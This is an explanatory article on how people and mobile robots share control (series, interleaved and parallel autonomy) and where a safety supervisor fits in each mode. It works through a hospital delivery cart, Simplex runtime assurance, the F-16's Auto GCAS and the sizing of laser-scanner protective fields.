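# Series, interleaved and parallel autonomy in mobile robots, and the place of the safety supervisor

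## What are the three ways for a person and a mobile robot to share control?

Mobile robots move themselves around in spaces where people may also be. They include hospital delivery carts, warehouse transport vehicles, tracked machines in collapsed buildings, and cars with automatic steering. Hardly any of them operate without a person involved, and a classification designed for cars names three ways to share control. In *series autonomy*, the person gives an order, such as a destination, and the robot carries it out by itself. In *interleaved autonomy*, the person and the robot take turns in control, as when the person takes over because the robot is stuck. In *parallel autonomy*, the person drives while an automatic system runs all the time and corrects unsafe commands.

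In all three arrangements, the person is the *operator*, who may ride on the machine, walk beside it or sit in another building. *Control authority* means the power to determine what the motors, brakes and steering do at a given moment. The definition is narrow because "control" alone is ambiguous. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated road vehicles, strongly discourages phrases such as "the driver has control" because lawyers and control engineers mean different things by them.

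A *safe state* is a condition the robot can reach and hold without danger. For most ground robots, that means standing still out of the way. SAE International calls the counterpart for road vehicles a "minimal risk condition" and gives the example of a car that pulls onto the shoulder, turns on its hazard lamps, disables its propulsion and summons roadside assistance. What counts as safe depends on the place. A cart that stops in the doorway of an emergency department is not in a safe state, because it blocks the way. The *safety supervisor* is the part of the robot that checks commands or motion against safety limits and can change or stop them.

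### A delivery cart in a corridor

Take a hospital delivery cart with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and brakes that take off 1 m/s every second. From top speed it needs 1.5 seconds to stop, and in that time it travels v²/2a = 1.5²/2, or about 1.13 m. A visitor steps out of a doorway 2 m ahead and stands still. That leaves the cart 0.87 m to spare, which it covers in just under 0.6 seconds, and braking has to begin before then. (These figures ignore sensor delay and leave no gap in front of the visitor, so a real cart would brake earlier.)

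In series autonomy, a nurse controls the cart's motors only through its software. The nurse taps "ward 4" on a screen, route-planning software turns the order into a path, and a motion controller turns the path into wheel speeds. When the cart's own scanner detects the visitor some minutes later, the software determines whether to brake or steer around them. The nurse may be on another floor and never learn that there was a visitor. The nurse needs to act only once per delivery, which on a 300 m trip means once in 200 seconds or more.

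With interleaved autonomy, the trip starts the same way, and the software again does the stopping because nobody watching a screen could take over within 0.6 seconds. This time, the visitor has met a porter with a bed, and together they block the corridor. The software finds no way past, so the cart sends a request to an operator in a control room. The operator watches through the cart's camera and sets the wheel speeds with a joystick for the next half minute, then gives control back. The software holds control authority and does the perceiving and deciding for most of the trip, and the operator takes over all three for those thirty seconds. The operator acts seldom, at times that depend on conditions in the corridor, and drives continuously until giving control back.

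In parallel autonomy, a porter walks behind the cart and drives it with a lever while an automatic system limits its speed. The system measures the free distance *d* ahead and calculates the highest speed from which the cart can still stop in that distance, √(2ad), where *a* is the cart's braking deceleration. Suppose the porter holds the lever fully forward as the cart approaches a visitor. At 2 m the limit is 2 m/s, which is more than the cart can do, so the porter's command reaches the wheels unchanged. Below 1.13 m the limit is lower than the cart's top speed, and the system starts to slow the cart. The limit is 1 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s at 12.5 cm, and the cart stops in front of the visitor with the lever still fully forward. If the porter steers towards the free side of the corridor, the free distance increases and the lever has its full effect again.

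In this mode, both the porter and the system perceive the surroundings. The porter sees a person and chooses where to go, while the system detects an obstacle at a certain distance and sets only the maximum speed. The porter also has to act continuously, because the cart doesn't move by itself in this mode.

### From the golf club to the guardian

The division in this form goes back to Gill Pratt, a roboticist who ran a disaster-response robot competition at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and then became head of Toyota's research institute. Pratt set it out in a talk on 7 April 2016, recorded in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016), and illustrated each mode with a pair of people.

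In series autonomy, the person and the robot work like a commander and a subordinate. The commander orders a tyre change, the subordinate changes the tyre, and the commander checks the result before issuing the next order. The disaster competition showed why this is useful. The organisers degraded the link between the operators and the robots, at times cutting it for up to 30 seconds. A hospital cart at top speed would travel 45 m in 30 seconds. The robots that coped used a built-in model of what the operator would have them do, while the operators used a simulation of what was happening at the robot's end. Pratt's rule of thumb was that the less information can pass between person and machine, the more autonomy the machine needs.

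In interleaved autonomy, the person and the robot take turns in control, like a pilot and co-pilot, one telling the other "You have control." Pratt linked this to what car engineers call the handoff problem. A car that drives itself under some conditions may warn its driver between a few seconds and half a minute before it returns control, and the driver may not be ready in time.

In the Toyota Research Institute transcript, the analogy for parallel autonomy is a parent and a child who both hold one golf club. "Their control efforts sum," and the parent pushes less and less as the child learns. Pratt's laboratory example was a woman with quadriplegia who steered a robot arm through a brain implant. The implant's signal had begun to degrade after several years, and she could not get a cube into a box without help. The assisting software inferred from the arm's movement what she was trying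 to do and added small forces in that direction. With this help she always succeeded, and she could not tell when it was on.

Later in the same talk, Pratt used "parallel autonomy" in a rather different sense, to mean a "guardian angel" that steps in only when an accident is near. Pratt's example was anti-lock brakes, which repeatedly release and restore some of the brake pressure when a driver on ice presses hard on the pedal, whatever the driver's foot is doing. The system withholds part of the braking the driver asks for instead of adding its effort to the driver's. The two meanings were mixed from the start, though, because at the end of the talk Pratt showed the woman with the implant again, now opening a door, and called her assistant a guardian angel too.

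A year later, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) defined the three types for vehicles in *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model*, work that Toyota Research Institute helped to fund. In series autonomy, the driver orders the vehicle to execute a function. In interleaved autonomy, the driver and the system take turns operating the vehicle. In parallel autonomy, the driver drives while the system works in the background as a guardian angel. A parallel system should follow the driver's commands as closely as possible, a principle called minimal intervention, and keep the probability of a collision below a set threshold. In their standard example, a driver trying to turn left across oncoming traffic presses the accelerator too soon, and the system stops the car from entering the junction.

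Averaging the two inputs moves the cart differently from the guardian rule. Suppose the porter commands 1.5 m/s, the machine commands zero, and the wheels receive the average. The cart then rolls at 0.75 m/s and is still moving at that speed when it reaches the visitor. Under the guardian rule, the cart follows the porter's command in full until only the stopping distance remains, after which the command has no effect. A designer who prefers to combine the inputs could give the machine more weight as danger grows. Schwarting and colleagues describe earlier systems that did this, and they call a linear combination the most intuitive way to merge the two inputs. But a weighted sum keeps the cart from hitting the visitor only if the machine's weight approaches one in time, and the sum then acts as a limit on the porter's command.

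Schwarting and colleagues' system is not a pure guardian either, and works somewhat like the parent's hand on the golf club. It is always active and gently nudges the driver back towards the middle of the lane before the situation becomes critical, so that a later intervention can be smaller and doesn't startle the driver.

The modes differ in the kind of command the person gives. "Ward 4" is a goal, and the machine chooses every movement needed to reach it. A lever position specifies the movement for this instant, so the machine decides only whether that movement is safe. The names "series" and "parallel" suggest a difference in wiring instead. In series, the person's command would pass through the machine on its way to the wheels, and in parallel, the person and the machine would act on the wheels side by side. The golf club and the robot arm fit that description, but the guardian of Schwarting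 and colleagues does not. It is called parallel, yet it is wired in series, because the driver's steering and acceleration go into a planner and only the planner's output goes to the vehicle.

Later work on vehicles has mostly used "parallel autonomy" in the guardian sense. *CARPAL* (2020), on predicting what a driver is about to do, defines it as a shared-control framework that monitors the driver and intervenes before an unsafe event. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) describes Toyota's version in the same way, with the driver steering and a safety system that can override the driver when it detects immediate danger.

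### What "shared autonomy" can mean

Many robotics papers would class the porter and the guarded cart as "shared control" or "shared autonomy", but both terms also cover systems other than guardians. The history of the terms partly explains this. According to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey of the field by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025), the umbrella term used to be *supervisory control*, in which an operator issues high-level commands and an automatic routine carries them out. This is close to series autonomy. In the early 1970s, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began to use *shared control* for systems that monitored the operator's inputs, inferred the task and took suitable action. The term was used alongside *traded control*, an older name for interleaved autonomy, in which person and machine alternate. "Shared autonomy" came into use about twenty years later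 with ROTEX, a German experiment with a robot in space that closed small sensor loops by itself, for instance while turning a shaft.

Shared control began as help with a task and has largely remained so. For their survey, Hagenow and colleagues searched two robotics journals and one conference for 2020 to 2024, found 405 papers and kept 195. In 111 of them, the main benefit to the person is better input: the machine refines a coarse or clumsy command, often by guessing the goal and blending its own action with the person's. That group also includes methods that keep a drone or a wheelchair from hitting things, so the survey puts guardians under the same heading as systems that guess the person's goal. Only 20 of the 195 papers concern navigation robots, while assistive robots and general manipulation, mostly arms and hands, make up about half. Twelve papers use traded control, which the survey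 counts as shared control or shared autonomy even though the person and the robot never act at the same moment.

Some researchers have proposed reserving "shared control" for systems in which the person sets the level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it automatically. Hagenow and colleagues report this proposal but use the terms interchangeably, arguing that both will stay popular anyway.

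Other terms can also mislead because papers use them differently. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) defines shared autonomy as blending the actions of a human "pilot" with those of an assisting "copilot", and notes that earlier systems relied on a hand-tuned number to set how much each contributed. Pratt had used a pilot and a co-pilot to describe the mode in which nothing is blended. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) reverses the roles, so that the AI system proposes an action and the person checks it, either taking it as advice or authorising it before anything happens. In that scheme, teleoperation, full autonomy and alternation between them are the special cases in which an action goes ahead without a check.

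For a mobile robot, the most important distinction is between help towards a goal and protection from harm. If the porter has a weak grip and steers only roughly towards the third door on the left, a goal-assisting cart guesses the door and straightens the course. It may do this very well and still run into the visitor if it was designed to detect doors but not people. A guardian stops for the visitor but does not help find the door. The two can also fail separately. Goal assistance fails when the guess about the porter's intention is wrong, whereas the speed limit √(2ad) does not depend on intention and fails when the measured distance or the assumed braking is wrong. "Parallel autonomy" in the guardian sense is therefore the more exact term for the cart, and "shared autonomy" needs explaining wherever it appears.

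### Why the modes are not levels of automation

The modes seem to form a scale of how much the machine does, with the guarded driver at the bottom, turn-taking in the middle and the robot that carries out orders at the top. The best-known scale of this kind, in the SAE standard, runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system controls steering, speed or both while the driver supervises. At Level 3, it does all the driving but may call on a person to take over. From Level 4 up, it has to reach a minimal risk condition without help.

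The committee did not intend even these levels as a ranking. SAE International calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that people rank them anyway. They also report wide agreement that the levels deal poorly with collaboration between person and machine, such as haptic shared control, in which driver and system both exert force on the steering wheel. Their own data are limited to a three-hour workshop with seven experts and some reading of manuals and media, but the wording of the standard supports them on this point.

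The parallel mode has no place on the scale. SAE International leaves out emergency braking and stability control because they intervene only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. While a person drives, a car with no electronic help and a car that brakes by itself before a collision are therefore both at Level 0, and a much more capable guardian would not raise that level. A system like that of Schwarting and colleagues, which continuously makes small corrections, is harder to classify because it is arguable whether it meets SAE's test of performing part of the driving on a sustained basis.

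The international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is now marked for revision, so some of this may change. The simpler schemes that Kim and colleagues review would not help much. The German highway research institute, for example, sorts driving into assisted, automated and autonomous according to the driver's role, which would put a guardian in the same "assisted" category as cruise control.

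Pratt used a chart with two perpendicular axes. The vertical axis shows improvements in series autonomy, the "chauffeur", and the horizontal axis shows improvements in the guardian. Progress on one does not move a vehicle along the other, although better perception and planning serve both. A guardian protects someone who drives, but someone who cannot drive at all needs a chauffeur. Turn-taking has no axis of its own and falls on the vertical one, wherever the chauffeur is good enough to drive some of the time but not all of it. Pratt also compared the chauffeur and the guardian on reliability and liability.

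### Several modes in one robot

In practice, engineers build robots that switch between modes rather than staying in one. *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform* (Naser, 2017) describes a full-scale car that runs under manual driving, full autonomy or a parallel controller, and reports extensive tests on closed tracks. The same software can also serve two modes. The planner of Schwarting and colleagues looks for a safe path that departs as little as possible from the driver's input. Without the part about the driver's input, it follows the lane and avoids other cars by itself, and they note that the method also suits fully autonomous vehicles. They tested it only in simulation, with recorded human driving styles, so Naser's car is stronger evidence that the modes can be combined on a real machine.

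Production cars also mix modes. SAE International describes a single vehicle with ordinary driving at Level 0, adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a highway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automatic valet parking at Level 4. From the user's perspective, only one of these is engaged at a time.

The hospital cart could use all three modes in one delivery. It starts in series autonomy when the nurse gives the order. When the bed blocks the corridor, the operator in the control room takes over for a while, which makes the trip as a whole interleaved. If the designers leave the speed limit on during that time, the operator steers past the bed under the same √(2ad) rule that limited the porter's speed, and that part of the trip is parallel autonomy. The operator probably needs the limit more than a porter standing in the corridor, because the operator drives through a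 camera with a narrow view and a delayed picture.

Series and parallel autonomy describe what the operator's command does at a given moment, whether it sets a goal or a movement, while interleaved autonomy describes how control passes back and forth between operator and robot over a trip. What happens within each turn is a separate choice, so a cart described as "interleaved" may or may not have something checking the operator's joystick commands.

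## What is a safety supervisor, and where does it sit in each mode?

The √(2ad) speed limit on the hospital cart is about the simplest safety supervisor possible, since it reads one distance and caps the speed. Most robots need a supervisor that does more. To describe any supervisor, it is enough to say what it senses, which commands it can veto, what it does in place of a vetoed command, and how independent it is of the part it checks.

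*Using Collision Monitor*, from the open-source navigation package Nav2, covers a typical supervisor for ground robots. The monitor reads the laser scanner, depth camera or sonar directly, without using the planner's map, and can block any velocity command on its way to the motors. Depending on which zone an obstacle is in, it stops the robot, cuts its speed to a set fraction, or slows it to keep it at least a set number of seconds from a collision. If that minimum is two seconds, the hospital cart could travel at 1 m/s when it is 2 m from a visitor, half the speed that √(2ad) allows.

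Nav2's monitor is only partly independent of the planner. It is a separate program with its own route to the sensor data, so errors in the planner's map don't affect it. But it runs on an ordinary processor and may share its scanner with the planner. Nav2's developers offer it to users without a safety-rated scanner or controller, and say it has no hard real-time safety certification.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, separated the two parts more strictly on a small rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. The supervisor reads only the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions, because distances estimated from camera images are less reliable. It caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in an outer zone and at 1 m/s in a middle zone. If an obstacle enters the inner zone, it stops the rover, and a person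 has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. Both parts run on one computer board, but a hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, keeps their processors and memory separate. The supervisor's side controls the lidar and the motors and has no internet connection.

When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle (100 milliseconds). They also simulated an attack in which an outsider doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The supervisor cut the speed wherever the walls were close, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

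The isolation is incomplete, though, because the network gets its distances from the supervisor's side, so both depend on the same lidar and preprocessing. The preprocessing discards every point above 0.5 m, the height of the rover, and keeps three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. If the lidar doesn't register a glass door, neither the network nor the supervisor can detect it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant computing remains vulnerable to faults that the copies share, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap.

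### How Simplex works

The rover follows an arrangement called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha summarises as "using simplicity to control complexity". It has three parts: a capable controller without a safety proof, a simple controller with one, and a switching rule that determines which of them drives the motors.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha introduces the idea of a safety supervisor with a sorting example. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, it uses the slow program. So the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

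A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to establish that a steering command is correct. But the supervisor only needs to check whether the simple controller could still rescue the robot after the command takes effect. If it could, the supervisor lets the command through, even if the command is a poor one.

On the hospital cart, the capable controller is the route-following software, and the simple one applies the brakes. Suppose that the supervisor runs every 50 milliseconds, in which time the cart travels 7.5 cm at top speed, and that a visitor stands 2 m ahead. Each cycle then has four steps:

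1. The route-following software proposes a command, here to continue at 1.5 m/s.
2. The supervisor predicts where the cart would be one cycle later.
3. It checks whether the cart could still brake to a stop from there, which takes 1.125 m.
4. If so, the command goes to the motors. If not, the supervisor discards it and applies the brakes.

The first eleven commands pass. By then the visitor is 1.175 m away, and a twelfth would leave only 1.10 m, so the supervisor brakes and the cart stops 5 cm from the visitor. This margin depends on the prediction being right. If the brakes took a tenth of a second to engage, the cart would roll another 15 cm at full speed and hit the visitor at about 0.45 m/s.

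In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors matter on a real urban delivery robot with the same top speed as the cart. The robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path, as it would on a pavement, while the researchers injected faults into the capable controller. In an idealised simulation, a look-ahead of one 50-millisecond cycle kept the robot within 98 cm of the path. With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 m, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. A look-ahead of half a second mostly kept it within the limit, and three-quarters of a second always did, with a maximum deviation of less than 69 cm.

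A longer look-ahead makes the supervisor intervene earlier than strictly necessary. The researchers also found this margin by experiment, so the proof covers only the modelled robot, and tests have to cover the ways the real robot differs from it. Even so, on an urban test track, with a neural network trained on human driving and a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the supervisor took over only about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Each check took 0.03 milliseconds on average.

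Simplex also needs a rule for giving control back. Jäger and colleagues return it only once the robot is well inside the region from which the simple controller can recover. If control switched at the same boundary in both directions, small disturbances could switch it back and forth many times a second. Engineers call a supervisor *latched* if it keeps control until a separate release condition holds, like the rover's stop, which stays on until a person acknowledges it. Nav2's stop zone is unlatched and releases the robot as soon as the obstacle has gone.

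*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple backup controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the capable controller's job. The cart's backup has to stop the cart but doesn't need to find ward 4. An airliner cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to keep it flying. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller derives from the control laws of the older 747. That controller is hardly simple in the everyday sense, but Sha counts it as simple because engineers had used those laws for more than 25 years and understood them well.

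*Runtime assurance* is the family of methods that includes Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that watches the machine's state and the primary controller's output, and a backup that replaces or modifies that output when safety requires it. A supervisor that modifies commands is a *safety filter*. It replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, so the cart would slow from 1.5 to 1.4 m/s where Simplex would brake hard.

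The primary controller may be software or a person. Hobbs and colleagues emphasise that the safety mechanism doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so its proof still holds after someone retrains the neural network or another porter takes the lever. Sha also treats people as components that nobody can verify. For example, a hospital patient can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe regardless of how the patient uses it.

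### Where the supervisor goes

A supervisor that works with any primary controller can be used in all three modes. Its position relative to the operator, the planner and the motors is different in each mode, and so are the mistakes it can catch.

In series autonomy, the operator's order goes to the planner, and the planner's velocity commands go through the supervisor to the motors. Nav2's developers require the collision monitor to be the last program that processes velocity commands. If a program that smooths the robot's acceleration came after the monitor, it could turn an emergency stop into a gradual one, and the robot would hit the obstacle.

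This supervisor checks motion and has no information about the order. If the only route to ward 4 leads through an isolation area, the supervisor will pass every velocity command as long as the cart endangers no one in its path. A second check can screen the order. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one for cars, which tests whether a high-level command would still allow the vehicle to complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Suppose the cart has battery power for 400 m, ward 4 is 300 m away, and the nearest charger is 200 m beyond it. The check would refuse the order at the start, whereas a collision monitor would let the cart run out of power in a corridor. The check can also run slowly, because the cart is still standing at the nurses' station. But if the nurse taps "ward 4" and means ward 5,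 the order will pass both checks as long as it is feasible.

In interleaved autonomy, a switch selects whether the planner's commands or the operator's reach the motors, and the supervisor has to sit after this switch. If it sits before the switch, on the planner's branch, the operator's joystick commands go to the motors unchecked, even when the operator is steering the cart past a bed through a camera. Engineers can easily make this mistake when they add a joystick to a robot that already drives itself, because the quickest way is to connect the joystick straight to the motors.

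Separate supervisors on the two branches would check both drivers but not the switch between them, which can itself be dangerous. With a half-second look-ahead, each of Jäger and colleagues' two backup controllers kept the real robot within the 1 m limit when used alone. When the system could switch between them during a recovery, the robot broke the limit three times in 43 interventions, straying by up to 1.11 m. The researchers traced the violations to the switch. Both controllers were automatic, so the result does not carry over directly to a person with a joystick, but a switch to a person is unlikely to be easier to keep safe.

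The supervisor may therefore also decide whether a switch is allowed. On the cart, it could require a working video link and a speed well below √(2ad) before the operator gets control, or simply require the cart to stand still. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig note in *Subsystem Safety Filtering* that existing schemes for shifting authority between person and robot rely on rules of thumb. A supervisor placed after the switch limits the damage when such a rule triggers a switch at the wrong moment.

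In parallel autonomy, the supervisor sits between the operator and the motors, and it is the autonomous part of the system. The guarded cart has no separate planner to avoid people. The supervisor must also be checked, because if it misses an obstacle, only the porter can prevent a collision, and if it brakes for no reason, it overrides a porter who was right.

The F-16 fighter has a guardian of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that its developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Preventing collisions came last because pilots switch off a system that endangers or annoys them. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would be enough. Software and hardware tests check for missing signals and implausible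 data, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. If a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS does not activate, and the pilot flies without its protection. The pilot can also interrupt a manoeuvre.

Unlike an aircraft, the cart can stop if its distance sensor fails. Stopping is usually right in a corridor but wrong in the doorway of an emergency department. A compromise would be to let the porter keep driving at up to a fixed limit of 0.3 m/s, a speed from which the cart stops in 4.5 cm. This limit needs no distance sensor, but the porter must watch for people.

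Every check could need another check above it. Sha avoids this by making the last check simple enough to verify. Engineers have to show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it, that it always runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults they have assumed. A braking rule can meet these requirements. Schwarting and colleagues' guardian for cars would meet them less easily, because it repeatedly solves an optimisation problem, and they acknowledge that neither its convergence nor its running time is guaranteed. Such a guardian probably needs a simpler limiter beneath it.

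A filter can also work as designed and still miss a danger it has no data on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues simulated four drones on crossing paths, two flown by automatic controllers that stood in for human operators and two by a separate system. Without a filter, the drones collided 284 times. A filter on the operators' drones kept those two inside the permitted space and away from each other, but it had no data on the other pair, and 176 collisions remained. A single system that took account of all four drones prevented all collisions. The cart has the same problem if its scanner measures free distance at ankle height and the porter has stacked linen so high that it hits the door frame.

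### Why a person watching is no substitute

A *human supervisor* watches a robot that is running by itself and can intervene, usually in a few fixed ways such as stopping it. Many robots have one, but counting this person as the safety supervisor would leave out the automatic one.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 that shows how little time a person may have. An F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover at 12,500 feet, 11,000 and 9,000. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was an expert with a clear view and was paying full attention, but could only intervene by radio, which the unconscious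 student couldn't respond to.

The cart's supervisor has just under 0.6 seconds to start braking for a visitor 2 m ahead. With the rover's reaction time of 100 milliseconds, the cart would travel 15 cm before braking starts. If a person needs one second to notice the visitor and press a stop button, the cart would travel 1.5 m in that time, and the visitor would have to be more than 2.6 m away to be safe, or farther still if a video link adds delay.

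A remote person and the rover's supervisor are more evenly matched in what they can detect. The person sees through a camera, often with a narrow view and poor depth. The rover's lidar returns tens of thousands of points every tenth of a second, each with a measured distance. But the supervisor reduces those points to three numbers, while a person can see that the visitor is on crutches or that the wet floor ahead will lengthen the braking distance.

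Inattention is probably a human supervisor's greatest weakness. Schwarting and colleagues cite US figures that attribute 11% of accidents to driver distraction and a further 2.6% to fatigue, even though drivers have a car to steer. A supervisor may have nothing to do for hours and may be looking elsewhere when they need to intervene, as the safety driver was before a self-driving test car's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Watching several robots makes this worse. Someone who looks at ten carts in turn for two seconds each leaves every cart unwatched for 18 seconds at a time, in which it can travel 27 m.

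People are more useful when a decision takes judgement and there are seconds or minutes to make it. On the rover, the machine makes the stop, and a person decides whether it is safe to start again.

### Toyota's guardian as a check on its chauffeur

Toyota proposed to have its guardian supervise its self-driving "chauffeur" as well as human drivers. Fortune (2018) reported the plan for the e-Palette, a concept self-driving shuttle. Business customers could buy it with Toyota's chauffeur or install their own driving system, and the guardian would come with the vehicle as a safety net in either case. Pratt (2019), in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, repeated the plan and called it "the Toyota version of belt-and-suspenders".

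This makes the parallel supervisor a check on series autonomy, because the guardian can correct the chauffeur's commands before they reach the wheels. In Simplex terms, the chauffeur is the capable but unverified controller, and the guardian serves as both the switching rule and the backup. The idea is sound in principle, since this kind of supervisor doesn't depend on who or what produced the command.

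How much a guardian adds to a chauffeur-type system depends on how independent the two are. Toyota stated in December 2019 that the guardian could check chauffeur-type systems "from another point of view" and so provide redundancy. But on the research car that Toyota (2017) showed to investors, the guardian and the chauffeur used the same sensors and cameras, so low sun that blinded a camera would affect both. A chauffeur from another company would make the two more independent if it had its own sensors.

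The guardian is also complex. Pratt described a real three-car crash on a Californian motorway in which the guardian's best option would have been to accelerate out of the way. He also described a test in which it swerved around a car that had pulled out, then steered back into its lane. A guardian that does this has to predict how other vehicles will move, which is also one of the hardest parts of the chauffeur's job. It can prevent crashes that braking alone would not, but it is much harder to prove correct than a rule that only brakes.

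The way the guardian intervenes creates a further difficulty. Pratt said that it blends its own control with the driver's, without a sharp switch between them, and nudges the driver back towards safety. A person can feel a nudge and give way to it, but a chauffeur might treat it as a disturbance and steer against it, unless its designers had allowed for this. Jäger and colleagues warn that two blended controllers can cancel each other out. Pratt described no test of the guardian over a chauffeur, so it is unclear how Toyota meant to solve this.

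The table sets out the supervisor's place in each mode for a ground robot such as the hospital cart.

| Mode | Position | Trigger | Permitted action | Fallback | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | Between planner and motors, with an optional second check on the order | A command that leaves too little room to stop, or an order that the robot cannot complete or that leads into a restricted area | Slow or stop the robot, or refuse the order | Stand still out of the way and call for help | A feasible order that the operator gave by mistake |
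| Interleaved | After the switch, between whoever is driving and the motors | An unsafe command from either driver, or a request to switch at a bad moment | Slow or stop the robot, or delay or refuse the switch | Stand still until one side has clearly taken control | Joystick commands that bypass the supervisor, and the moment of the switch |
| Parallel | Between operator and motors | An operator's command that would make a collision unavoidable | Change the command as little as safety requires | Stop, or continue under a low fixed speed limit if the filter fails | Anything the filter does not sense or model, such as a tall load |

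## How is a robot that carries out orders kept safe?

After the nurse taps "ward 4" and walks away, nobody is at the cart's controls for the next few minutes, so the cart has to detect people and stop for them by itself, even if its planning software makes a mistake. Manufacturers of hospital and warehouse robots mostly solve this with a laser scanner that can cut the drive. The scanner protects a visitor who steps into the cart's path, but it doesn't keep the cart out of a ward it shouldn't enter.

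### From the order to the wheels

The order passes through three layers of software. Task software picks a free cart and turns "ward 4" into a job, such as collecting the meal trolley, taking it to the ward and returning to the charger. Route software chooses corridors, doors and lifts from a stored map, and may change the route once or twice in a trip, for instance if a lift is out of service. Motion software uses sensor readings to recalculate the path several times a second, and sends speed and steering commands to the motors. A warehouse vehicle has the same layers, but its orders usually come from the stock system.

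A safety-rated laser scanner works below all of this. It sweeps a beam across a flat plane near the floor and compares every measured distance with a stored outline in front of the cart, the *protective field*. When something is inside the field, the scanner switches off a signal that the drive needs to run, and the brakes engage, even if the motion software has found a good way around it. The scanner's signal also switches off, stopping the cart, if the scanner loses power or fails a self-test.

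This is Simplex in hardware, with the scanner as the switching rule and the brakes as the simple controller.

A hard stop can shift the load, and a cart that stops for everyone in a busy corridor makes few deliveries. The industrial vendor Fabrico therefore recommends two fields. The outer warning field slows the vehicle and sets off a light or a sound, and only the inner protective field triggers the safety stop. Suppose the cart's warning field reaches 3 m ahead and slows the cart from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the cart travels 1.45 m while slowing down. It is then 1.55 m from a visitor standing still at the edge of the field, and the motion software has time to steer around them.

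A cart that stops in time is still unsafe if it tips a linen trolley onto the visitor. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) wrote in a white paper on automated guided vehicles that the control system has to control speed, stability, load and steering safely, and that some of these functions rely on the brakes and on the detection of people.

### How long does the protective field have to be?

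The field must be at least as long as the distance the cart covers between the moment somebody enters it and standstill:

length = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + margin

Here *v* is the cart's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the braking deceleration. There is a delay because the scanner usually needs more than one sweep to confirm that something is there, the safety logic takes time to react, and the brakes take time to engage. If the delay is 0.3 seconds, the cart travels 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m before it begins to slow. Braking takes another 1.125 m, so the field has to be about 1.6 m long, plus a margin.

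For the visitor who stands 2 m ahead, the delay cuts the time to spare from just under 0.6 seconds to 0.28.

The margin covers measurement errors and brakes that perform worse than they did in the test. If a full load or a wet floor reduces the deceleration from 1 to 0.8 m/s², the braking distance grows to 1.41 m and the total to 1.86 m. A designer who expects such conditions might choose a field of 2 m.

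But a 2 m field in a hospital corridor will often have somebody in it, and it will touch a wall at every corner. Robots therefore adjust their field to their speed and steering angle. The table gives the cart's minimum field length at four speeds, without a margin.

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Minimum field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.09 m | 0.045 m | 0.135 m |
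| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.125 m | 0.275 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.125 m | 1.575 m |

A cart that slows to 0.5 m/s can pass through a doorway or close to a wall without stopping, but safety then depends on the speed measurement as much as on the scanner. If a faulty wheel sensor reports 0.5 m/s while the cart is moving at 1.5 m/s, the scanner uses the 0.275 m field. The cart covers that distance in less than 0.2 seconds and hits the visitor at full speed, before the brakes engage.

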